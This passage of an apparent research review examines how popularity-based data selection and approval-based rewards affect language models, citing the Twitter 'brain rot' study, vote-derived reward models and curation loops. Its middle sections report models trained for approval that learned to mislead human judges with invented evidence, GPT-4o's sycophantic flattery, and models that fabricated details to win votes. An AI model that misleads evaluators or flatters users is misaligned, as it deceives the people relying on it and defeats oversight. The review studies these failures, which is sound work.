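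The researchers gave each of four existing chat models continual pretraining, which is further training to predict text, using three passes over one of the datasets or a mixture. They then trained the models on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers to restore their ability to follow requests. For a fair comparison, they gave the original models the same instruction training. The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions, with an instruction to think step by step.

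| Model | Original | After ignored long posts | After popular short posts | Difference between the two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 3.9 |

The study's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 57.2%, comes from the model most sensitive to the posts. The other three lost between 4 and 7 points. Popular short posts lowered accuracy in all four models, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another.

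The damage in Llama 3 8B also depended heavily on the share of popular posts. Accuracy fell from 72.1% with no popular posts to 71.2% when they made up a fifth of the data, 69.3% at half, 64.1% at four-fifths, and 57.2% when all the posts were popular. Only 2.8% of the posts in the whole collection had more than 500 interactions, so a developer who added ordinary Twitter data to a training set would be far from the worst case.

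The models also did worse on RULER, a group of tests in which a model must find or combine information hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. Llama 3 8B scored 89.7 after training on ignored long posts and 71.0 after training on popular short ones. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 22.4% on a RULER task that required tracking which variables held a particular value. Qwen 3 4B lost less than one point on RULER overall.

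### Popularity and length

The popular posts were short and the ignored ones long, so the main comparison can't show whether length or popularity caused the damage. Xing and colleagues therefore selected new datasets for Llama 3 8B by one property at a time. They compared posts of fewer than 30 tokens with posts of more than 100, and separately compared posts that had more than 500 interactions with posts that had none.

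| Test | Effect of short posts | Effect of popular posts | Effect of popular short posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| RULER | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (higher is worse) | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Popularity had a larger effect than length on reasoning, where accuracy fell from 70.7% to 54.1%. Length had a larger effect on finding information in long texts, probably because a model trained only on short posts gets no practice at connecting distant passages. Length also had a much larger effect on safety, measured by how far the model complied with harmful requests.

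Popular posts of any length damaged reasoning slightly more than popular short posts did, even though short posts were also harmful. Differences of two or three points are probably within the variation between training runs, so the safest reading is that popularity has a separate effect on reasoning, but its size is uncertain.

It remains unclear which features of popular posts cause this harm. The popular short posts were more negative and angrier than the ignored long ones and referred more often to their authors. They used about as wide a vocabulary and contained fewer duplicates, so repetition can't explain the harm. Xing and colleagues suggest that incoherence, unreliable facts or poor reasoning in the posts may be responsible, but did not measure any of these separately. Topic could also matter, because the two datasets were not matched by subject, and posts about sport or celebrities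 may attract far more interactions than posts about software.

### Popular posts compared with ordinary text

Ignored long posts are a strange control. Only 1.3% of the posts in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so the experiment compared two unusual kinds of post. In an October 2026 revision, Xing and colleagues added a random sample of Twitter posts and text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, as more ordinary controls. They again trained Llama 3 8B, using the same amount of text and the same procedure.

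| Training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | ARC-Challenge without reasoning | RULER | Risk score for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ignored long posts | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular short posts | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on cleaned web pages lowered the original model's accuracy on the main reasoning test by 10.6 points, while training on popular short posts lowered it by 20 points. About half the loss from popular posts might therefore have occurred with almost any text. The remaining gap is still substantial, at about 9.5 points whether popular posts are compared with web pages or with random posts. This gap is a better estimate of the harm from choosing popular short posts than the 14.9 points in the main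 comparison.

On the other measures, most of the gap between popular and ignored posts also appears with random posts. RULER scores were 13.3 points lower after training on random posts than on ignored long ones, and only another 5.4 points lower after training on popular short posts. Half the posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, so this loss probably comes mainly from training on short text. When the model answered science questions without reasoning first, it scored only 0.7 points lower after training on popular short posts than on random ones. Compared with random posts, popular ones mostly cause a further loss in written reasoning.

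Xing and colleagues also gave the models a personality test, and the effect on psychopathy scores differed between models. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7, a result that has attracted attention, but even ignored long posts raised it to 39.7. Qwen 2.5 7B's score never rose above 2.6, whatever the share of popular posts in its data, and Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on popular short posts. These results are better evidence of how unstable Llama 3 8B's answers became than of what models learn from popular posts.

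### Skipped reasoning

Errors on ARC-Challenge suggest how training on popular posts lowered performance. Xing and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3 8B trained on popular short posts with one trained on short posts of any popularity, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify their wrong answers. The version trained on popular posts got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and 75% of those answers contained no reasoning, despite the instruction to think step by step. The other version got 402 wrong, and 30% of those answers contained no reasoning. Models trained on social media posts seem to learn the posts' abrupt style.

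Factual errors made up 12% of the mistakes, down from 33%, but a model that gives no reasoning has fewer chances to state a false fact. Among wrong answers that contained some reasoning, factual errors accounted for about 47% in both versions of the model. The popular posts evidently made the model much more likely to skip its reasoning, but there is no sign that they taught it false science.

The smaller loss on questions without reasoning is consistent with this. Training on popular short posts left accuracy 4.6 points lower than training on ignored long ones, compared with 14.9 points lower when the model was supposed to reason. In one exception, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy without reasoning on an easier set of science questions fell from 75.0% to 51.7%. But the model scored 77.2% when popular posts made up four-fifths of the data, so the low figure may be an accident of one training run.

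A model can also appear to lose an ability because of how a test asks for answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about training models to reason in Greek, reports that common-sense accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in all 12 fine-tuned versions it tested. The drop was an artefact of how the test elicited answers, and the models had not forgotten anything. The drop in Xing and colleagues' study is much larger, but it involves skipped reasoning, which a different prompt might partly reverse.

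Xing and colleagues showed the model criticisms of its answers and asked it to revise them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticisms, the model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original after six rounds, and made fewer mistakes. When the model criticised itself, it skipped less reasoning but got more answers wrong. The researchers conclude that the damage goes deeper than the format of the answers. That may be true, but GPT-4o-mini could also have supplied knowledge that the smaller model never had, so the improvement doesn't show how much ability the smaller model had left.

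### Incomplete recovery

Further training helped only a little. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which gave the model 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular posts contained. The best result was still 17.3 points below the original model on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 points below it on RULER, and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less than the instructions did.

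This evidence is not enough to call the damage permanent. Training on C4 had lowered the original model's reasoning score to 66.6%, so it was unlikely to bring a damaged model back to 77.2%. The instruction examples came from Alpaca, a general collection with many short answers, and a model that has stopped reasoning may need examples of worked reasoning instead. Xing and colleagues deliberately avoided data designed for the benchmarks because it could have raised the scores without repairing the model more broadly. Giving the same extra training to the models trained on random posts or web pages would allow a fairer estimate of how much damage remains.

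### How far the result extends

All four models were already chat assistants before training on the posts, which reverses the usual order. Further pretraining can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, and this explains part of the effect. Before training on the 5,000 instruction examples, Llama 3 8B scored 80.7 on RULER after ignored long posts and 29.6 after popular short ones. After the examples, the scores were 90.9 and 71.8, so the gap shrank by more than half. But the gap on ARC-Challenge grew slightly, from 5.2 to 7.1 points.

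The dataset was also tiny. Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly five million times as much text, and popular posts in that data would have been mixed with books, articles and code. A small dataset can change a model this much only if each training step changes it a lot, which depends on the learning rate. With a tenth of the usual learning rate, the gap in RULER scores between the models trained on popular and ignored posts shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points. With ten times the usual rate, the model trained on popular posts scored 25.2% on ARC-Challenge without reasoning, about the same as guessing, and even the model trained on ignored posts fell to 37.0%.

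Larger models may be affected too. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell from 57.8% to 52.7% after it was trained on popular short posts. But this test had no control group, and the smaller model had also lost accuracy after training on ignored posts and web pages, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss was due to popularity.

The result also doesn't transfer easily to other sites. Xing and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about social media in general, since discussions on Reddit, for example, are longer and organised by subject. WebText differs even more, because it contains articles from elsewhere on the web that were selected using Reddit votes, rather than the Reddit posts themselves.

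No independent team seems to have replicated the experiment yet. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same posts, but to test methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Some of the most useful criticism of the original study comes from controls that Xing and colleagues added themselves. An earlier version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, reported 74.9% accuracy after training on long posts that had been ignored, while the revised paper reports 72.1%. The change is small compared with the main effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few percentage points.

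### From popular errors to false answers

The experiments on models support only part of the argument against selecting data by popularity. They show that it can make a model worse at writing code that passes tests and at reasoning through science questions. Neither *SantaCoder* nor the Twitter study checked whether the popular data contained more errors, or asked the trained models about particular false claims in it.

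A second comparison in the Twitter study suggests that false content wasn't the main cause. Xing and colleagues had a GPT model sort posts into junk and high-quality groups, and its instructions listed misinformation, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims among the signs of junk. Llama 3 8B scored 67.7% on ARC-Challenge with reasoning after training on the junk and 76.6% after training on the high-quality posts, a smaller gap than between popular and ignored posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts removed the gap. The junk group also included clickbait, spam and boastful holiday posts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misinformation, which Xing and colleagues leave to future work.

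There is separate evidence that models learn false claims from fluent text. Tian and Rizoiu's models came to favor false capitals after training on many confident statements of them, but the researchers chose those statements without using reader votes. No one has tested whether selecting data by popularity brings in enough false claims to change a model's answers when the data also contains true claims.

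Chen and colleagues classified Stack Overflow answers as secure or insecure, and each answer also has a vote score, so the answers would suit a small experiment. A researcher could fine-tune one model on a random sample of the answers and another on a sample weighted by votes, then give both the same security-related coding tasks. Weighting by votes would nearly halve the share of secure examples, so if models learn popular errors in proportion to their frequency, the second model should write clearly more insecure code.

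## Human approval as the training signal

A model trained on popular posts learns to imitate what people have already written. When developers use approval as a reward instead, the model may write something false that appears nowhere in its data, and training reinforces it if people like it.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning reduce the distance between the model's outputs and the training text. Reward training has no target text to match. If 10% of the example answers are charming but wrong, a model trained to imitate them will give such answers about 10% of the time, whereas a model rewarded for charm will give them more and more often as training continues.

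The usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits this, and Zhu and colleagues consider it essential. But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it discourages correcting an error as much as introducing one.

### Turning votes into rewards

Old forum votes give developers millions of free examples for training a reward model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives a formula for answers on Stack Exchange, the group of sites that includes Stack Overflow. An answer with $u$ upvotes gets

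$$\text{score}=\text{round}\left(\log_2(1+u)\right)+a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a negative vote count gets −1. For an accepted answer with 31 upvotes, $\log_2 32=5$, and acceptance brings the score to 6. An unaccepted answer with 3 upvotes scores $\log_2 4=2$.

Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point takes about twice as many upvotes, and 1,000 upvotes earn only 10 points. Acceptance adds one point, so an accepted answer with 15 upvotes ties with an unaccepted one with 31.

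The next step is to draw two differently scored answers to the same question and label the higher-scoring one as better. This produced 5.8 million training pairs. The reward model learns to score the better answer in each pair above the other. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so scores of 6 and 2 count the same as scores of 3 and 2.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for the subject's popularity but not for an answer's age. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats age as a confounder on Stack Overflow, because answers gain votes and acceptance simply by being posted earlier. A hasty answer posted within five minutes can easily outscore a careful one posted the next day. The extra point for acceptance may not reflect correctness either, since the accepted answers in Chen and colleagues' Java study were no more secure than the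 rest.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* also describes 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia's edit history. The Wikipedia pairs come from edits that reversed suspected vandalism, with the restored text treated as better. These reversals track truth more closely than votes do, since vandals often insert false statements. But Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the pairs when the three sources were combined.

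Models first trained on comparisons alone also typically did worse on later tasks than models without that training. The training became useful when the model also learned to predict the text of the better answer. The paper's explanation is that comparisons alone teach trivial features, such as length. A generator can then exploit these features. In a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a language model rewarded by a predictor of Stack Exchange votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

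### What forum votes leave out

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examined what a reward model learns from votes in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They trained a small model on 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, averaging 3.4 answers each, to score answers with more upvotes above those with fewer.

ChatGPT then answered questions using either relevant or irrelevant passages. The reward model trained only on upvotes scored the answer based on relevant passages higher in just 30.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 19.4% when the model was also given the relevant passages.

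One likely reason is that forum voters rarely see irrelevant answers. A model trained on their votes learns to rank answers that are all more or less on topic, with few irrelevant ones to learn from. Rosset and colleagues also blame noise in the votes and the difference in style between people's answers and ChatGPT's.

Their remedy was to keep the votes and add five kinds of training pair, each with a winner chosen in advance:

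- an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question;
- an answer written with evidence from a web search beats one written without it;
- an accurate answer beats a version in which ChatGPT has falsified the claims but kept them believable;
- an answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages;
- a combination of the two most upvoted answers beats any answer with fewer votes.

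The researchers tested the reward model by asking people to compare different language models' answers to 500 difficult research questions and measuring how often it agreed with the majority.

| Training pairs | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to related questions | 34.2% |
| Plus answers with and without evidence | 56.5% |
| Plus falsified answers and irrelevant passages | 65.9% |
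| Plus combined answers | 66.8% |

Training on the full set of pairs raised a model's agreement with the judges from worse than guessing to slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The model, which has about 220 million parameters, also scored answers based on relevant passages above those based on irrelevant ones in 92.8% of cases.

As a side effect of adding the pairs with falsified answers, Rosset and colleagues' reward model favoured evidence-based answers over evidence-free ones less often. When the model was given the evidence, the rate fell from 69.5% of pairs to 22.8%. The falsified answers were corrupted copies of evidence-based ones and were ranked below evidence-free answers in training, so the model may have learned to give lower scores to answers written in the style of those that cite evidence. Adding the remaining pairs raised the rate to 79.0%.

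This experiment shows that votes alone can make a bad reward model. However, the judges gave their preferences without checking the answers against known facts, so the final score still measures approval, though more careful approval. Rosset and colleagues also did not use their reward model to train a language model, which might have exposed new weaknesses.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models for human approval and measured correctness separately. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every one of about 34 tests.

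The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with individual judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another.

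Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
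| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training with one kind of reading reward, the judges did worse than chance. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

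The faults are hard to find by other means because nobody trained these models to deceive. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted faults in another model, but it did no better than chance on these outputs.

The time limits probably explain much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and hardly anyone can read that much in three minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about quick ratings than about careful expert review. It also used small models (7 billion parameters) from 2023 or early 2024, so its figures are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people.

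### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the rewards used to train the model. The update made the model sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

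OpenAI had trained the update with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. One new reward came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes its changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

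Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favor flattery over honesty, even if the ratings are just as accurate as before. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$ points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

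The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI gave only an early assessment of how these changes combined, and it has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It also did not report whether the updated model made more factual errors, so the episode is direct evidence about flattery but only indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

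User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Users' reactions had helped to cause the sycophancy, so a trial based on those reactions was unlikely to reveal it.

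In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when people come to regret following bad advice, such as advice to resign on impulse, but it would help less with errors they never discover. In its later statement, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to pay more attention to testers' doubts, even when the metrics look good.

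### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competition for approval in three settings: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience voted for one. The audience was 20 invented people with short biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini.

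The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a second version, which usually won more votes, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for various kinds of harm. The table shows the share of harmful messages before and after training for the second version.

| Setting and type of harm | Qwen: contests won against the original | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: contests won against the original | Llama: harmful messages |
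|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, populism | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, harmful encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

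The best-known result is Qwen's on social media. The trained model won 57.5% of contests against its original version, but its rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 had died. Llama also won more votes in the same setting, but its disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter. The paper's abstract makes the results look more uniform, partly because it pairs gains in sales and elections with harms from a different model or training method.

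The audience saw only the two competing posts, not the article, so it could hardly have penalised the false death toll, and an invented detail could win votes without being exposed. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They had told the models to stay truthful, but the increases occurred anyway.

Some results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age, income and education, on average populism rose by 19% and sales misrepresentation by 18% relative to the original models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77% with one training method and fell by 12% with the other.

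Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the result with the simulated audience, which seems to have predicted people's taste in sales pitches quite well. Participants only said which description made them more likely to buy, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed false claims. There was no human test for elections or social media.

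The experiment suggests that training for approval can increase false claims when the audience has no way to check them, but the effect varies a lot between models, subjects and audiences.

### The arithmetic of a curation loop

El and Zou's basic method trains a model on its own winning messages, without a reward model inside the training step. Repeating the method creates a curation loop. Ordinary use of image generators can create one too. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset, JourneyDB, on which other developers can train new models.

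Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. Suppose a model in round $t$ produces output $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$, and users see $K$ outputs at a time. Each output has a reward $r(x)$, which measures its appeal. Users don't always choose the most appealing output, but they choose it more often. If $v(x)$ stands for $e^{r(x)}$, the chance that they pick the first of the $K$ outputs is

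$$\frac{v(x_1)}{v(x_1)+v(x_2)+\dots+v(x_K)}$$

The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. If it does so perfectly, its probabilities are

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,v(x)}{v(x)+v(y_1)+\dots+v(y_{K-1})}\right]$$

where the average covers the other outputs, $y_1$ to $y_{K-1}$, that might appear beside $x$. The factor $K$ is there because $x$ could fill any of the $K$ places. As $K$ grows, the sum in the denominator approaches $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$ over the model's outputs, which leaves

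$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two of them, $a$ and $b$. After $t$ rounds,

$$\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\;e^{t\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $e$ to the power of $a$'s reward advantage over $b$. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as reward training with a penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$. Five rounds of choosing and imitating therefore have the same effect as one run of reward training with $\beta=0.2$, even though the model is trained only on the chosen outputs, without scores.

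Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and gives a wrong but appealing answer 10% of the time, so the odds of the wrong answer are 1 to 9. If the wrong answer's reward is higher by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, its odds double each round. Its share rises to 18% after the first round, 47% after the third, 78% after the fifth and 99% after the tenth.

Giving users fewer outputs to choose from slows the process. With four outputs, as on Midjourney, the wrong answer's share under the exact formula is 15% after one round and 57% after five. At a 10% error rate, all four outputs are correct about two-thirds of the time, so the user can't pick the wrong answer.

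Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges on the outputs with the highest reward, which keep their initial proportions relative to one another, while all other outputs disappear. If the correct answer were the more appealing one, the loop would remove the wrong one just as thoroughly, because nothing in the mathematics favours errors. As with weighting by votes, whether correct answers become more or less common depends on the covariance between appeal and correctness, but the loop applies the same preference again in every round.

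Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object and animal. A classifier stood in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the picture showed, the mix of subjects still became more and more uneven, apparently because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. If readers prefer confident answers, a similar loop might shift a model towards the subjects or claims that are easiest to state with confidence.

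### How reference data limits the drift

Developers rarely train only on a model's selected outputs. If they also mix in fixed reference data, such as the original human-written text, each round pulls the model back towards its starting point. With a share $m$ of reference data, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=m\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-m)\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

when users choose among many outputs. In the example, the reference data gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If $q$ is the wrong answer's current share, doubling its odds turns it into $2q/(1+q)$, so its next share is $0.1m+(1-m)\,2q/(1+q)$. Repeating this calculation gives the following results.

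| Share of reference data | Wrong answer after five rounds | Wrong answer in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% |
| 10% | 63% | 82% |
| 25% | 44% | 57% |
| 50% | 23% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 11% |

Even a little reference data keeps the error from taking over completely, but keeping the error rate near its starting level takes much more. No amount brings the rate below 10%, because the reference data contains the error too.

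Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for such mixtures. The average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting level, so users still get more appealing outputs. The model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data, provided that selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter when users choose among four outputs. Training can also stabilize with larger shares, as the table shows, but the distance guarantee does not cover them. In the image experiment with confidence as the reward, a mixture with two-thirds real pictures kept the ten subjects in roughly equal proportions while the average reward still rose.

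These results assume that users choose honestly. Wei and Zhang (2025) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that real data alone may not protect the retraining loop if a competitor pays people to pick bad outputs. A developer also has to know which data is real. If selected outputs spread across the web and a later crawl collects them as ordinary text, the data treated as real will already contain the drift.

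### When tastes change too

The mathematics so far treats users' tastes as fixed, but people may come to like what they often see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this effect to the loop. They represent users' tastes as a list of numbers, $w_t$, with one number for each feature of an output. After every round, tastes move a little towards the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

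$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is how fast tastes change, not the strength of a penalty. As evidence that tastes change, Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on their subject.

When each model is trained on the outputs people preferred from the last one, with no reference data, the most appealing output takes over if people's tastes stay fixed, but almost any output can take over from a large enough head start if their tastes change. For example, a model might give a wrong answer 60% of the time to readers who have no initial preference between the right and wrong versions. If their tastes stay the same, the share stays at 60%. If they gradually come to prefer the more familiar version, they pick the wrong answer slightly more often, the next model gives it more often, and it becomes more familiar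 still, so the error can take over just because it was common at the start.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users for 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. The results show that the loop can lock in an early preference, but they are weak evidence about the effect of changing tastes. The users' tastes moved only 1% of the remaining distance in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had about 82% of its weight. Fixed tastes would probably have given much the same outcome.

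With 90% real pictures in the training data, both groups of users ended up with similar, nearly equal shares of all ten subjects. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leads the loop to a single outcome, whatever the initial tastes. With the experiment's settings, however, the proof applies only if selected outputs make up no more than about one in ten billion training examples, and the actual share was one in ten. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the experiment was stable, and experiments are still needed to determine how much reference data a real system needs.

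The choice of reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep pictures of frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output each, when users at first preferred aeroplanes. An even mix of all ten subjects failed when it made up half of the training data, leaving the four kinds at 6 to 8% after 20 rounds, but succeeded when it made up 80%. A mix designed to favour the four kinds succeeded when it made up only 33%, at about two-thirds of the cost of the larger even mix.

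A developer could try to protect correct answers in the same way, by giving them a larger share of the reference data than they have on the web. The developer would first need a way to identify the correct answers, and the users' choices in the loop are not enough for this because they record only what people preferred.

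## Quality and source labels that the model can read

Dropping, weighting and rewarding all require a developer to settle what counts as good text before training is over. With a visible label, the doubtful text stays in, and part of that choice can wait until the developer uses the model. The label may be a classifier's verdict, a score or the address of the website that a page came from. (Makers of image generators put similar tags in captions.)

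### Conditional training

Korbak and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method called conditional training. They split every document into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in code, and scored each one automatically. Segments that reached a threshold got a "good" token in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" one. The model learned to predict the whole sequence, tokens included:

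$$c^1,\;x^1,\;c^2,\;x^2,\;\dots$$

Here $x^i$ is a segment and $c^i$ is its token. The researchers generated text by prompting the model with the good token.

Labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. A likely reason is that documents mix good and bad text. If a forum thread has fifty sentences and one is an insult, a single label for the thread will be wrong either for the insult or for the other forty-nine sentences.

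The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The researchers tried to make them produce less toxic language, less personal data, and less Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's style guide. A classifier rated the toxicity of 4,096 texts from each model. The average probability of toxicity was 1.41% after ordinary pretraining and 0.11% after conditional training. The conditionally trained model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, so labelling the toxic text and keeping it did not visibly harm the model's general ability.

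Labels reduced toxic language and personal data more than filtering did, while filtering was better at preventing untidy code. But on the personal data and code tasks, filtering left the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model, which suggests a loss of general ability. Some of this loss may come from repetition, because the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the others and so had to repeat the documents that were left. On the HumanEval coding test, however, only the filtered model matched ordinary pretraining when given 100 attempts per problem, and the labelled model solved fewer problems.

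Korbak and colleagues found that using labels throughout pretraining worked better than fine-tuning on scored text for the last half or the last tenth of the same data. The model trained with labels from the start produced about 1.3 detected items of personal data per 1,000 characters. The best fine-tuned models produced 1.8 when fine-tuning covered half the data and 2.3 when it covered a tenth. A model that first learns to write unwanted text from unlabeled data apparently has trouble unlearning it.

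The early labels also gave some protection against hostile prompts. On personal data, the labelled model took ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to become as bad as the fine-tuned model was after one. But its scores kept getting worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off. A clever enough prompt can still bring out the bad text because the labelled model has learned to write it. If a filter removes that text from the training data, the model learns much less of it.

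Google's PaLM 2 (2023) used such tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text, and Korbak and colleagues report good results on toxicity. Labeling only a fraction means the developer has less text to score.

### Guessing the source

A model without labels has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose a corpus mixes pages from Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction for the next token is then a weighted average over the two sources:

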